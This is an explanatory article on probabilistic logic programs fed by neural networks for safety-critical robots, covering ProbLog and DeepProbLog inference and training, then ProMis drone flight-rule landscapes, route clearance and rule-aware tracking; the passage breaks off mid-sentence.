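# Probabilistic Logic Programming with Neural Perception for Safety-Critical Robots

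## Probabilistic logic programs and how neural networks feed them

Probabilistic logic programming combines if-then rules with probabilities. A programmer writes the rules and assigns a probability to each uncertain basic statement, and the program computes how likely a given conclusion is. This is useful for robots because they must follow rules that people can state in a sentence, such as stopping for pedestrians, but get nearly all their information about their surroundings from sensors and from software that sometimes misinterprets the sensor data.

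In such a robot, a neural network, meaning a statistical model fitted to many examples, takes a camera image and returns a number, say 0.2 for "person ahead". Written rules then derive what follows if a person is ahead. The network handles perception because it is very hard to write rules for what a person looks like in pixels. But there is little reason to collect thousands of near-collisions to train a network on a stopping rule that a safety engineer can write in seconds. The rules are also white-box, meaning a person can read them, trace how they led to a result, and change them. A person cannot inspect the network in this way, and the rules use its number without checking it.

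### Facts, rules and queries

Take a warehouse robot that must stop if a person is ahead, or if the floor is wet and the load is heavy. In ProbLog, a probabilistic logic language from the university KU Leuven, the whole program takes five lines:

```
0.2::person.
0.5::wet.
0.4::heavy.
stop :- person.
stop :- wet, heavy.
```

The first three lines are probabilistic facts, which are basic statements with a probability attached. The last two are rules, where `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". Two rules with the same left-hand side are alternatives, so either one is enough to make `stop` true. A query is a statement whose probability we want to compute, and here it is `stop`. Real programs mostly use variables, so a single rule such as `stop :- person(X), in_path(X)` covers every person the camera detects.

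Rules can also contain "not", which has a different meaning in logic programs than in ordinary logic. In a logic program, "not `stop`" holds exactly when `stop` cannot be derived from the rules and facts. This is called negation as failure, and it relies on the closed-world assumption that whatever does not follow from the program is false. Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2013) give a small example in *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas*. Read as ordinary logic, the statement "a if b" is compatible with three situations: both false, both true, or a true and b false. Read as a logic program, it is compatible only with both being false, because nothing in the program makes b true and so nothing makes a true either.

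This convention is important for safety rules. Suppose the engineer adds `go :- not stop`. The robot may now go whenever the program fails to derive a reason to stop, even if there is a hazard that nobody wrote a rule for, such as an open loading dock. The engineer can reverse this default with an equally valid program that states permissions instead of prohibitions, for instance `go :- path_clear, floor_dry`. If either fact is missing, the robot stays still.

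### From facts to the probability of a conclusion

What does it mean for `stop` to have a probability, when only the three facts came with one? The standard answer is the distribution semantics, which Fierens and colleagues trace to Taisuke Sato's work of 1995. Imagine deciding each probabilistic fact by the toss of a biased coin. One complete set of outcomes, together with everything the rules derive from it, is a possible world. If $F$ is the set of facts that came out true and $p_i$ is the probability of fact $f_i$, the world $w_F$ has probability

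$$P(w_F) = \prod_{f_i \in F} p_i \prod_{f_i \notin F} (1 - p_i)$$

and the probability of a query $q$ is the total over the worlds that contain it:

$$P(q) = \sum_{F:\, q \in w_F} P(w_F)$$

The multiplication in the first formula assumes that the facts are independent, so knowing whether one holds doesn't change the probabilities of the others. *DeepGraphLog for Layered Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) still states the semantics in this form. Two network outputs computed from the same blurred image can easily violate this assumption.

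Three facts give eight worlds for the warehouse robot.

| Person | Wet | Heavy | Probability of the world | Stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04 | yes |
| yes | yes | no | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06 | yes |
| yes | no | yes | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04 | yes |
| yes | no | no | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06 | yes |
| no | yes | yes | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16 | yes |
| no | yes | no | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24 | no |
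| no | no | yes | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16 | no |
| no | no | no | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24 | no |

The eight probabilities add up to 1. The robot must stop in the five worlds with a "yes" in the last column, and their probabilities add up to 0.36, so the probability that it must stop is 0.36. Weighted model counting means adding up the probabilities of the worlds in which a statement holds, as we did here.

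No row in the table has a person ahead and no stop. Such a world has probability zero whatever probabilities are attached to the facts, just as Fierens and colleagues point out that a burglary without an alarm is impossible in their example program. The rule therefore holds without exception inside the program, but the robot may still fail to stop for an actual person. Suppose someone is standing in the aisle and the network gives a probability of only 0.02 that a person is ahead. The program then computes the probability of stopping as 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2, or about 0.22, and if the robot's builders have set it to brake above 0.3, it drives on. Somebody has to choose and defend the 0.3, because the logic does not contain the threshold or weighing of consequences needed to turn a probability into an action.

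The same table can be used to reason backwards from a stop to its likely cause. The worlds with a person have a total probability of 0.2, and the stop condition holds in all of them. It holds with probability 0.36 overall, so the probability that a person was present, given a stop, is 0.2 / 0.36, or about 0.56. This is probably the more useful direction for an engineer investigating an unexplained halt. Fierens and colleagues built a new version of ProbLog that can take this kind of evidence on any statement in the program and answer several queries at once, which the first ProbLog system could not do.

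Rules can also be recursive. With facts such as `0.7::link(a,b)`, each possible world is a map with a particular set of connections, and a recursive definition of `path` gives the probability that one place is reachable from another. A warehouse robot could use this to estimate whether it can reach a location when some aisles may be blocked.

### Circuits, and what they cost

Nobody wants to list worlds for a serious program. Each additional fact doubles the table, and thirty facts already give more than a billion rows. ProbLog avoids the table by way of a circuit, a graph of additions and multiplications that takes in the probabilities of the facts and puts out the probability of the query. For the warehouse robot the circuit amounts to

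$$P(\text{stop}) = p + (1 - p) \times w \times h = 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.36$$

where $p$, $w$ and $h$ are the probabilities of `person`, `wet` and `heavy`. One subtraction, two multiplications and one addition replace eight rows.

The factor $(1-p)$ prevents double counting and is easy to overlook. Translating the two rules directly, with "or" as plus and "and" as times, gives 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.40. This is too high by 0.04, the probability of the world in which all three facts hold, because both rules apply in that world and the sum counts it twice. An "or" can become a plus sign only if its branches can never be true together, and an "and" can become a multiplication only if its parts share no facts. The hard step is rewriting a set of rules until it meets both conditions, which is called knowledge compilation.

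*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) breaks ProbLog's procedure into four steps. First, the system grounds the program by working backwards from the query, filling in the variables and dropping whatever doesn't affect the answer. It would drop a fact about the robot's battery, since no rule for `stop` mentions it. Second, it rewrites the remaining rules as one logical formula, here "stop if and only if person, or wet and heavy". Third, it compiles the formula into a sentential decision diagram, a data structure that satisfies the two conditions above. Fourth, it puts probabilities on the leaves, replaces "or" with addition and "and" with multiplication, and evaluates the result.

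Exact inference is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. If every fact has a probability of one half, all worlds are equally likely, so the probability of a query is the number of worlds in which it holds divided by the total number of worlds. Computing the probability therefore also gives the count. Counting the solutions of a logical formula is the standard example of a #P-complete problem, where #P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions there are, while NP problems ask whether there is one. Exact inference is therefore #P-hard, and no known method handles every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the program. Even approximating the count with a guaranteed relative error is NP-hard in general (Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt, 2024, *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*).

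Knowledge compilation still requires this computation, but moves it to a stage where a robot sometimes has time for it. Evaluating a compiled circuit takes time proportional to its size, and the same circuit can be reused when the camera delivers new probabilities. In the largest program Manhaeve and colleagues tried, a simplified poker game, grounding and compiling took an average of 1.3 seconds per example, while running the network and evaluating the circuit took 0.05 seconds. A controller that has to decide ten times a second could evaluate a circuit for each decision, but not compile one. They also saved compiled circuits for reuse. In a task about adding two handwritten digits, all the queries reduced to 19 circuits, one for each possible sum.

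In the worst case, however, the circuit grows exponentially with the number of facts, and compiling it even once is impractical. Darwiche and Marquis (2011), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, compare many compiled forms by how compact they are and which questions each can answer in polynomial time. An engineer choosing a form has to consider both. Compilation also helps only while the structure stays the same. If the camera detects a fourth person when the circuit allowed for three, or if someone edits a rule, the system has to compile again unless its designers prepared circuits for those cases in advance. AIhub's *Think like a human* (2023), an article on logic programming in robotics, identifies the computational burden of combining deduction with probability as the main limitation still to overcome.

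Approximation can reduce the computation, but the choice of method matters for safety rules. One method is to draw random worlds and count how often `stop` holds. Maene and colleagues cite an older result that the number of samples needed for a given relative accuracy is inversely proportional to the probability being estimated. For a hazard with a probability of one in a million, an estimate within 10 percent at 95 percent confidence takes several hundred million samples, up to a constant factor. Another method keeps only the $k$ most probable ways of deriving the query. With $k$ = 1, the warehouse robot would keep either "person" or "wet and heavy", each with probability 0.2, and report 0.20 instead of the true 0.36. Dropping derivations can only lower the estimate, which is unsafe for a stopping rule because the robot may not stop when it should.

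*DPNL* (2026) continues work on exact methods by adapting a classic search procedure that settles one fact at a time. After each choice, the algorithm assumes that every undecided fact is true and uses ordinary Prolog inference to check whether the query could still follow. If the robot's floor is dry and nobody is ahead, even a heavy load cannot produce a stop, so the search can close that branch without considering the load. This shortcut works only for programs without negation. When a rule contains "not", making more facts true can remove a conclusion as well as add one, so the check no longer shows whether the query could follow.

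### A network in place of a number

So far the 0.2 in front of `person` has been a constant in a text file. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, made what now looks like the natural next move and let a neural network supply it. They called the new construct a neural predicate. Written in their notation, the first line of the robot's program becomes

```
nn(person_net, [Image]) :: person(Image).
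```

with the stopping rule changed to refer to `person(Image)`. When a query comes in, the system runs `person_net` on the current image and puts its output where the constant used to be. If the network chooses among several classes, such as a dry, wet or icy floor, its outputs become a set of mutually exclusive alternatives whose probabilities sum to one. This evaluation of the network, slotted in after grounding, is the only change to the four steps. Everything above about worlds, circuits and hardness carries over.

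The standard demonstration uses photographs of handwritten digits. The program contains one neural predicate, which classifies a digit, and one rule, which adds two digits. Suppose the images show a 0 and a 1, and the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 for "zero" and 0.1 for "one", and the second 0.2 for "zero" and 0.6 for "one". The digits can sum to 1 in two ways (0 + 1 or 1 + 0), so the probability of that sum is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50.

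DeepProbLog was influential more for how it trains the neural network than for how it plugs the network into the program. The circuit consists of additions and multiplications, so it is differentiable, and a training signal can pass back through it into the network. Maene and colleagues write the derivative of the query's probability with respect to a fact's probability as the query's probability if the fact is true minus its probability if the fact is false. If a person is ahead, the robot stops with probability 1. Otherwise, it stops with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The derivative of `stop` with respect to `person` is therefore 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.32 for `wet` and 0.40 for `heavy`.

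DeepProbLog computes the answer and its derivative in a single pass through the circuit, instead of computing the two cases separately. Each node carries a pair, its value and its derivative, and DeepProbLog combines the pairs from the leaves upward using the ordinary rules of calculus. For the derivative with respect to `person`, the leaf "person" carries (0.2, 1) and the leaf "no person" carries (0.8, −1). The product of `wet` and `heavy` carries (0.2, 0), since it does not depend on people. Multiplying this pair by the "no person" pair gives (0.16, −0.2), and adding the "person" pair gives (0.36, 0.8).

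Suppose the training data contain this scene with only the label "the robot should have stopped". A usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the right answer, and its derivative at 0.36 is −1/0.36, or about −2.8. The chain rule multiplies this by 0.8 for `person`, 0.32 for `wet` and 0.40 for `heavy`, giving roughly −2.2, −0.9 and −1.1. If networks supply all three facts, backpropagation starts from these values to adjust each network's internal parameters. The update raises all three outputs and pushes hardest on `person`. However, the label doesn't identify which of the two reasons for stopping was the real one, and if it was the wet floor, the update has pushed the person detector in the wrong direction. With enough varied examples, such errors should mostly cancel out. Sometimes they don't, and the network learns a wrong meaning for a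 symbol that still yields the right training answers, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut.

Supplying known rules as logic lets the neural network learn from less data. In the digit task, Manhaeve and colleagues trained on pairs of images labelled only with their sum. With 30,000 pairs, DeepProbLog reached 97.2 percent accuracy and a conventional network without the addition rule reached 93.5 percent. With 300 pairs, the figures were 67.2 and 23.6 percent, though DeepProbLog's results at that size varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points. The conventional network had to learn a hundred combinations of digits, while the neural predicate had to learn only ten digits because the program supplied the addition rule. The task used clean images of single digits, which are very different from an image of a forklift half-hidden behind a pallet.

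Maene and colleagues proved that computing the exact derivatives for training is #P-complete, like the counting used in inference. They also found that sampling is least reliable early in training, when it is most needed. The network's outputs are then close to random, so hardly any sampled world satisfies the label and the estimated derivative is useless. On sums of four-digit numbers, it took about 700 training steps before sampled derivatives resembled the true ones. Many popular approximations had trouble with problems that an exact method could still solve easily.

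### Training through the rules, or beside them

A robot builder who wants to combine networks and rules can either train the network through the rules, as DeepProbLog does, or train it separately on images that people have labelled "person" or "no person" and attach the rules afterwards. The two approaches are easy to confuse because the finished programs can look identical.

Training through the rules requires fewer labels, since data about outcomes are often easier to collect than data about every symbol, but it also ties the meaning of each symbol to the rules used during training. Attaching the rules afterwards requires more labelling, but `person` then means what the labellers meant by it, and an engineer can test the detector by itself on images with known answers. For a safety-critical robot, that is a considerable advantage. The engineer still needs the derivatives to see how perception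 errors affect the program's conclusions. If the detector's probability is 0.1 too low, the probability of `stop` is 0.08 too low. *DeepSWIP* (2026) addresses a harder version of this question by treating neural predicates as estimators inside a causal program and analysing how their errors affect "what if" conclusions.

A network trained through one set of rules can still work when the rules change, at least where its symbols have come to mean what people expect them to mean. Manhaeve and colleagues trained a digit reader through the single-digit addition rule, then used it without further training in a program that adds two-digit numbers. It reached 93.4 percent accuracy, against 95.2 percent for a reader trained on the new task.

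NeurASP, SLASH and Scallop belong to the same family. NeurASP connects neural networks to answer set programming, a relative of Prolog in which one program may have several acceptable solutions. SLASH extends this approach so that probabilistic circuits, as well as ordinary networks, can supply the probabilities. Scallop is based on the database language Datalog and records which facts support each conclusion in what *DeepSWIP* calls provenance circuits. It usually keeps only the most probable derivations to stay fast.

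Robots used probabilistic logic well before these systems existed, with separately built vision software supplying the facts. In *Learning Relational Affordance Models for Robots in Multi-Object Manipulation Tasks*, Moldovan, Moreno and colleagues (2012) let a robot learn from handling pairs of objects what its actions do, in a form that also applies to other objects. In a later version, *Relational Affordances for Multiple-Object Manipulation*, Moldovan, Moreno and colleagues (2017) used a hybrid probabilistic logic program, which also handles continuous quantities such as the distance a pushed object moves, drawn in one example from a bell curve around 3 centimetres. They gave an iCub humanoid arranging tasks such as placing the small objects to the left of the larger ones. It reached the goal in about 62 percent of 120 runs, 80 of them on the physical robot and the rest in simulation.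 In *Relational object tracking and learning*, Nitti, De Laet and De Raedt (2014) used the same kind of program to track objects during packaging, where many items stay out of sight for long periods and the program has to rely on written common-sense knowledge about physical objects. The earlier work most similar to the warehouse example is *Semantic and geometric reasoning for robotic grasping* by Antanas, Moreno and colleagues (2018), whose rules ran in ProbLog, according to *A Review on Intelligent Object Perception Methods* (2019). Their vision software might report a cup with probability 0.56 and a can with 0.36, and the rules, given that the object had exactly one handle, raised the probability of "cup" to 0.98. Another rule used negation as failure: an object suits a task if the task is possible for it and the program cannot derive that it is impossible, as it can for pouring liquid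 into a can. On a real arm with a two-finger gripper, a grasp was within reach in 35 of 45 trials, and the robot succeeded in 22 of those. In tests on simulated objects, when Antanas and colleagues passed on only the vision software's top guess, accuracy in choosing which part to grasp fell by about three points. Accuracy in choosing a suitable task fell by four to six points in two of three settings and stayed the same in the third.

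## Drone flight rules as a map of compliance probabilities

Many flight rules for small drones concern the drone's position, such as how far it is from buildings, how close it is to the pilot, and whether people are underneath. Probabilistic Mission Design, or ProMis, takes such rules as a logic program and computes, for each point in an area, the probability that a drone there satisfies all of them. An operator can view the output, called a mission landscape, as a coloured map, and a route planner can use it to weight possible routes. *Mission Design for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles using Hybrid Probabilistic Logic Programs* (Kohaut, Flade and colleagues, 2023) introduced the system, and *Probabilistic Mission Design for Neuro-Symbolic Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Kohaut, Flade and colleagues, 2025) connected it to neural networks. The group works at TU Darmstadt, Honda Research Institute Europe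 and TU Eindhoven.

Three parties contribute to a ProMis program. The manufacturer supplies the sensors and perception software, a public authority supplies flight rules and the boundaries of closed areas such as airports, and the operator adds rules for the particular mission. The operator may tighten the authority's rules but not override them. The programming language doesn't enforce this restriction, so whether it holds depends on how the programmer combines the rules.

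### From an uncertain map to probabilistic facts

The map data come from OpenStreetMap, which volunteers maintain and where a road or building may be a few metres out of place. A drone that is 20 m from a building on the map could be 14 m from the real one. ProMis handles this by making many slightly different copies of the map. Each feature, such as a road, is a set of corner points joined by lines and labelled with a type. In copy number $n$, the software moves every corner point $v$ of a feature to

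$$v^{(n)} = \Phi^{(n)} v + t^{(n)}$$

where the matrix $\Phi^{(n)}$ rotates, stretches or shears the feature and $t^{(n)}$ shifts it. The software draws both at random from distributions that describe how inaccurate the map is. In their 2025 experiments, Kohaut and colleagues used only shifts, with a variance of 10 in each direction, which means a typical error of about 3 m if the unit is square metres. They made 50 copies of a square kilometre of Darmstadt.

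ProMis then measures the same location on every copy. For "distance", it fits a bell curve using the mean and variance of the 50 distances to the nearest feature of a given type. For "over", it counts how often the location lies inside a feature, so a point that falls within a park in 45 of the 50 copies gets a probability of 0.9. *StaR Maps* (2024) develops this step into a separate kind of map, the statistical relational map, which stores these distributions for each location instead of the shapes of roads and buildings. It also adds a regression model to the sampling to show where the estimates are poor and need refining.

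Fifty copies can easily miss rare errors. If a misplacement occurs in one copy out of a hundred on average, there is a 60 percent chance that none of the fifty will contain it. The fitted bell curve still gives the resulting distances some probability, but that probability then comes from the curve's assumed shape.

A larger problem is choosing the size of the random shifts. In ProMis' *Usage* guide, the developers write that they don't know how noisy OpenStreetMap is and made up the noise for demonstration. They tell users to insert the measured accuracy of their own sensors and maps. *StaR Maps* also leaves open how to gather uncertainty data for a wider range of map features. So the method carries map error through to the answer correctly only if somebody has measured that error.

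The third kind of fact, "change", comes from a neural network. Kohaut and colleagues trained ChangeFormer, an image model, on pairs of satellite pictures of growing suburbs taken before and after construction. The model extracts features from both pictures at four scales, compares them, and outputs the probability that something has changed at each pixel. ProMis writes this probability into the program as a probabilistic fact, for instance `0.15::change(x0)`. "Change" is thus a neural predicate whose network was trained separately from the rules.

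In the scene that Kohaut and colleagues show, the network missed some construction sites but found a building that was absent from OpenStreetMap. They compare its output with the labelled changes by eye, give no accuracy figure, and do not check whether 15 percent of the places given a probability of 0.15 had changed. The images come from a satellite, so they can show that the map is out of date but not that a crane has swung into the drone's path.

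### The published flight rules

ProMis programs are hybrid probabilistic logic programs. Besides probabilistic facts such as `0.9::over(x0, park)`, they contain clauses such as `distance(x0, building) ~ normal(20, 5)`, which give the distribution of a continuous quantity. To use this quantity as a condition, a rule compares it with a limit. The comparison `distance(x0, building) > 15` is true or false in each possible world, so it has a probability like any other fact. ProMis computes that probability from a formula where one exists, as it does for a normal distribution, and otherwise by sampling.

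The main example in the 2025 paper is an illustrative set of flight rules that Kohaut and colleagues wrote by hand. Its clauses are as follows.

| Clause | Content |
|---|---|
| `initial_charge` | Battery charge at take-off, a bell curve around 90 |
| `charge_cost` | Change in charge per metre flown, a bell curve around −0.1 |
| `weight` | Mass of the drone, a bell curve around 2 kg |
| `fog`, `clear` | Two exclusive kinds of weather, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 |
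| `vlos` | Visual line of sight: within 50 m of the operator in fog, 100 m in clear weather, or 400 m in clear weather over a bay |
| `can_return` | Charge remains after flying the distance to the operator twice |
| `permits` | Over a park, or within 15 m of a service or primary road, 10 m of a secondary road, or 5 m of a tertiary road, crossing or railway |

Suppose the drone is 80 m from the operator, ignoring uncertainty in that distance, and not over a bay. It is in sight in clear weather but not in fog, so `vlos` has probability 0.9. The drone is practically certain to meet the weight condition, because it weighs about 2 kg and the limit is 25 kg.

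The battery clause makes it too likely that the drone gains charge as it flies. It uses a normal distribution with an average charge loss of 0.1 and a second parameter of 0.2. Whether that parameter is a standard deviation or a variance, the probability of gaining charge is at least 31 percent. The program therefore assigns a probability above 0.3 to a safe return from any distance. The original paper used an average change of −0.2 and a spread of 0.1, which makes a gain in charge less likely.

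The final clause combines the others. With the location variable left out, it amounts to two rules:

```
landscape :- vlos, weight < 25, can_return.
landscape :- permits, can_return.
```

Either rule is enough, so a drone over a park that can return satisfies the program even if it is far out of the operator's sight or weighs 40 kg. Skipping the line-of-sight condition may be intentional, since the paper is about flying beyond visual line of sight, but this also skips the weight limit. The corresponding clause in the original paper required all five conditions: a permit, visual line of sight, registration, the weight limit and enough charge. White-box rules have the advantage that a reader can find this difference in a minute, though someone still has to compare the two listings.

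### Computing one location

A smaller program is easier to follow through to a number. Let a drone be allowed at a location if there has been no recent change and it is more than 15 m from the nearest building:

```
distance(x0, building) ~ normal(20, 5).
0.15::change(x0).
landscape(X) :- \+ change(X), distance(X, building) > 15.
```

The symbol `\+` means "not", and the 5 is a standard deviation in metres. The limit of 15 m is one standard deviation below the mean of 20 m. A bell curve has 84.1 percent of its probability above that point, so

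$$P(\text{distance} > 15) = \Phi\left(\frac{20 - 15}{5}\right) = \Phi(1) \approx 0.841$$

where $\Phi$ now stands for the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. The probability of no change is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. Only one of the four possible worlds satisfies the rule, the one with enough distance and no change, and its probability is 0.841 × 0.85 ≈ 0.715.

The multiplication assumes that the two facts are independent, but a newly built house nearby would affect both. The result also depends heavily on the assumed map error. Changing only the standard deviation from 5 m to 2.5 m would give 0.83, and changing it to 10 m would give 0.59.

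Repeating this calculation over a grid of locations produces the mission landscape. For a real program, ProMis does the weighted model counting separately at each point. The operator can change a limit from 15 m to 30 m and recompute the landscape without training anything.

### Tests of the landscapes

Kohaut and colleagues applied the 2025 rules to four kinds of site: a city park beside major roads, a bay on the Baltic Sea, a large road junction with pedestrian crossings, and the railway tracks near a station. The same program produced a plausible map at each site, with permitted strips along the rails and a larger permitted area over the water. This supports their point that one encoding of a country's rules could serve everywhere in that country. But the maps are only illustrations, because nobody compared them with an aviation authority's judgement or with surveyed positions of the roads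 and buildings.

Computing time grows in proportion to the number of points, so doubling the resolution in both directions quadruples it. Because ProMis computes each point separately, it can spread the work over several processor cores and still get exact results. In the original paper, cutting the area into tiles reduced the time further, until there were so many tiles that managing them took more time than it saved. On an eight-core desktop processor, estimating the map distributions and evaluating the rules each took about half of the total time. *Right in Time* (Kohaut, Flade and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 200 × 200 landscape of New York took about 42 seconds per update, or roughly a millisecond per point, and presents a much faster method.

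Another way to save time is to compute fewer points and interpolate between them. Most of a landscape is usually flat, with sharp changes at the edge of a park or road corridor. Kohaut and colleagues started with a 10 × 10 grid and added points in three ways: on progressively finer regular grids, where neighbouring values varied most, or where the uncertainty of a statistical interpolation model was highest. Choosing points by local variation was more efficient than using a regular grid. Their "ground truth" was ProMis's own output at 200 × 200 points, so the measured error shows how well a coarse landscape approximates a fine one. A mistake in the map noise or the rules would appear in both and go undetected.

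### Programs that compile but misstate the law

Operators who can't write logic programs may describe their rules in ordinary language and have a language model translate them. Kohaut and colleagues gave the model DeepSeek their hand-written flight rules as an example, explained the elements of a program, and told it to use the relations "distance", "over" and "change". They show one request, the program the model produced, and the resulting landscape of Central Park in New York. This shows that the translation can work, but they did not measure how often it is right.

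A compiler catches any syntax error in the program a language model writes, so a malformed program never produces a map of compliance probabilities, and the error message can go back to the model for correction. This is an advantage over having a language model decide directly whether a flight is legal. However, the compiler can't check whether the program matches the law. If the law says to stay more than 50 m from a building and the program has `< 50`, the program compiles and marks the forbidden strip around the building as the permitted one.

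People also make such mistakes when they write rules without a language model. Under one rule in the ProMis guide, the drone is in sight of the operator within 500 m. A second rule, described as giving an extended range, puts it in sight within 400 m over a bay. The first rule already covers every point within 400 m, so the second has no effect. In the 2025 paper, the ordinary limit was 100 m in clear weather, so the 400 m limit over water did extend the range. Removing each rule in turn and checking whether the landscape changes would expose this kind of error. Finding other errors requires test locations for which someone who knows the law has written down the correct answer beforehand.

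### Clearing and improving a route

The ProMis project page lists path planning, automated clearance and the choice of mission settings as uses for landscapes. Clearance means deciding whether a planned route is acceptable. Kohaut, Flade and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Probabilistic Clearance, Explanation and Optimization*, compute the average probability of violating the rules at the $N$ points of a route:

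$$J = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left(1 - P(\tau_n)\right)$$

Here $P(\tau_n)$ is the landscape's value at point $\tau_n$. The route gets clearance if $J$ is below a chosen threshold. To find a good route, the method turns the grid into a network of connected points and runs a standard shortest-path search, using the probability of a violation as the weight for entering each point.

If the route fails, the explanation step recomputes it under other mission settings. In the paper's example, a drone had to cross a city park. With a standard licence, the best route failed by day and there was no valid route at night. With a special licence by day, the route passed. The optimisation step picks the best of these settings. The operator learns which setting to change, but not which rule failed or where. An engineer can find that out by querying parts of the program, such as `vlos`, along the route.

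The example is only an illustration. Its grid has 25 × 25 points over a square kilometre, so neighbouring points are about 40 m apart. One of its rules allows flight within 5 m of a tertiary road, and the resulting 10 m wide corridor can pass between the points without appearing in the landscape.

In *Hybrid Many-Objective Optimization in Probabilistic Mission Design*, Kohaut, Hohmann and colleagues (2024) planned routes on a much larger scale, over 169 square kilometres of Paris. They divided the city into 1 km tiles, planned two routes in each, and included altitude up to 300 m. Their planner considered compliance, energy use, noise, radio reception and the risk of injuring people on the ground. It first ran shortest-path searches with different weightings of these objectives, then smoothed the results and improved them with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of candidate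 routes and keeps the better ones. This produced a set of routes in which no objective could improve without another getting worse.

To summarise clearance without choosing a single threshold, they plotted the share of routes cleared at each threshold and measured the area above the curve, which they call the rejection area. If the thresholds run from 0 to 1, this area equals one minus the routes' average compliance score, so a smaller area is better.

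| Routes chosen for | Rejection area, standard licence | Rejection area, expanded licence |
|---|---|---|
| Low injury risk | 0.799 | 0.108 |
| Low noise | 0.188 | 0.056 |
| Good radio reception | 0.784 | 0.112 |
| Low energy use | 0.791 | 0.112 |
| Compliance | 0.213 | 0.037 |
| A balance of all five | 0.384 | 0.075 |

The expanded licence reduced the rejection area of the balanced routes by about 80 percent because, in this program, it removes every restriction except a 200 m distance from government buildings and embassies. Most of what violated the standard licence is therefore permitted. More surprisingly, under the standard licence the quietest routes scored slightly better than the ones chosen for compliance. This is probably because the noise model favours flying above roads, where traffic drowns out the drone, and the rules also permit flight near roads.

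These tests used simplified rules and map data, with no flights. Preparing the distributions and first routes took minutes, but the evolutionary search took much longer, so Kohaut and colleagues propose using the search to plan a network of routes in advance. Their rules also can't express requirements about time or sequence, such as leaving an area within two minutes of entering it.

### Why point probabilities do not give a route probability

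Averaging compliance probabilities over the points of a route can hide a guaranteed violation. A route with 99 points at probability 1 and one at probability 0 has an average compliance of 0.99 but is certain to break the rules. Kohaut and colleagues noticed in their clearance paper that long journeys can offset bad stretches this way, and they suggest a second threshold that excludes any single step too likely to violate the rules. This fixes the extreme case, but many small risks can still add up.

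The probability that the whole route complies depends on whether violations at different points tend to happen together. On a route with 20 points, all between 50 m and 100 m from the operator, each point has a 0.9 probability of being in sight under the published rules, because the probability of fog is 0.1. Fog affects the whole route at once, so the probability that all 20 points are in sight is also 0.9. Multiplying the 20 probabilities gives 0.12, which is far too low.

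Multiplying can also give a number that is too high. Suppose a drone must stay more than 15 m from a building, and passes 20 m from it on the west side, then 20 m from it on the east side. The only uncertainty is the building's east-west position, with a standard deviation of 5 m. Each point complies with probability 0.841. The first point fails if the building is more than 5 m further west than mapped, and the second fails if it is more than 5 m further east. Each failure has probability 0.159 and they can't both happen, so the whole route complies with probability 1 − 0.159 − 0.159 ≈ 0.683. Multiplying gives 0.708. If both points were on the west side, they would fail together and the route would comply with probability 0.841. The landscape has the same value at each point in both cases.

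In general, if the points of a route have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, those numbers alone only establish that

$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)\right) \le P(\text{whole route complies}) \le \min_i p_i$$

If each of 100 points on a route has a 0.99 probability of compliance, the probability that the whole route complies could be anything from 0 to 0.99. Assuming the points are independent gives 0.37. If the planner instead uses 200 points along the same path, each still at 0.99, the same assumption gives 0.13.

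ProMis can compute the probability at each point without using the others, so the work divides easily among processor cores. The ProMis papers describe these probabilities as independent, which is true of the computation but not of the violations, because the same misplaced building or the same fog affects many points.

The 50 map copies contain some of the missing information, but storing only a mean and variance for each location discards it. A planner with access to the copies could check the whole route on each one and count the copies in which every point complies. If it also drew the weather once per copy, fog would affect all points on the route together, as it should.

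### Predicting other traffic

A landscape can also help predict where other vehicles will go, assuming they mostly follow the rules. Kohaut, Divo and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *The Constitutional Filter*, which extends the particle filter, a standard tracking method that represents a vehicle's possible positions as a set of samples. An ordinary particle filter moves the samples forward according to a motion model, then gives more weight to those that agree with the latest measurement. The Constitutional Filter adds a third step that gives more weight to samples whose positions fit the rules. The group calls the program of rules that an agent is supposed to follow a "constitution".

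Some vehicles break the rules, and the rules themselves may be wrong. The filter therefore mixes the weights from the rules with a uniform distribution, in a proportion set by a trust ratio $\tau$ between 0 and 1. At $\tau = 1$ the rules have their full effect, and at $\tau = 0$ the method is an ordinary particle filter.

Kohaut and colleagues tested it on recorded ship positions around New York harbour. Their rules covered water depth, distance from land, anchorages and shipping lanes. They chose the trust ratio according to the type of ship, whether it was bound to shipping lanes and whether it seemed to be at anchor. Cargo ships mostly followed the rules, while towing vessels often did not. For about 89 percent of the ships, a trust ratio above zero gave the most accurate tracking. Part of this figure may be due to chance, because they picked the best of several values using historical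 recordings. With ten candidate values that made no real difference, a value above zero would still come out best for about 90 percent of the ships.

An update took 0.004 seconds with the ordinary filter and 0.83 seconds with the rules evaluated at 100 sampled positions. Computing the landscape beforehand reduced the longer time to 0.007 seconds, but this shortcut works only while the surroundings and measurements stay much the same. The experiment involved no drones, but it was compared with recorded movements, so it is better tested against reality than the flight landscapes are.

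### Allowing for the drone's own errors

A landscape gives the probability of compliance at a position, but a drone doesn't fly exactly where its planner sends it. Kohaut, Divo and colleagues (2025), in *The Constitutional Controller*, let the drone learn the size of its own position errors, which they call self-doubt. They recorded test flights and trained a neural network to output a distribution of the error $e$ for given conditions $\theta$: the speed, the heading and the controller settings. In slightly simplified notation, the planner then replaces the landscape's value at $x$ with its average over the places where the drone may really be:

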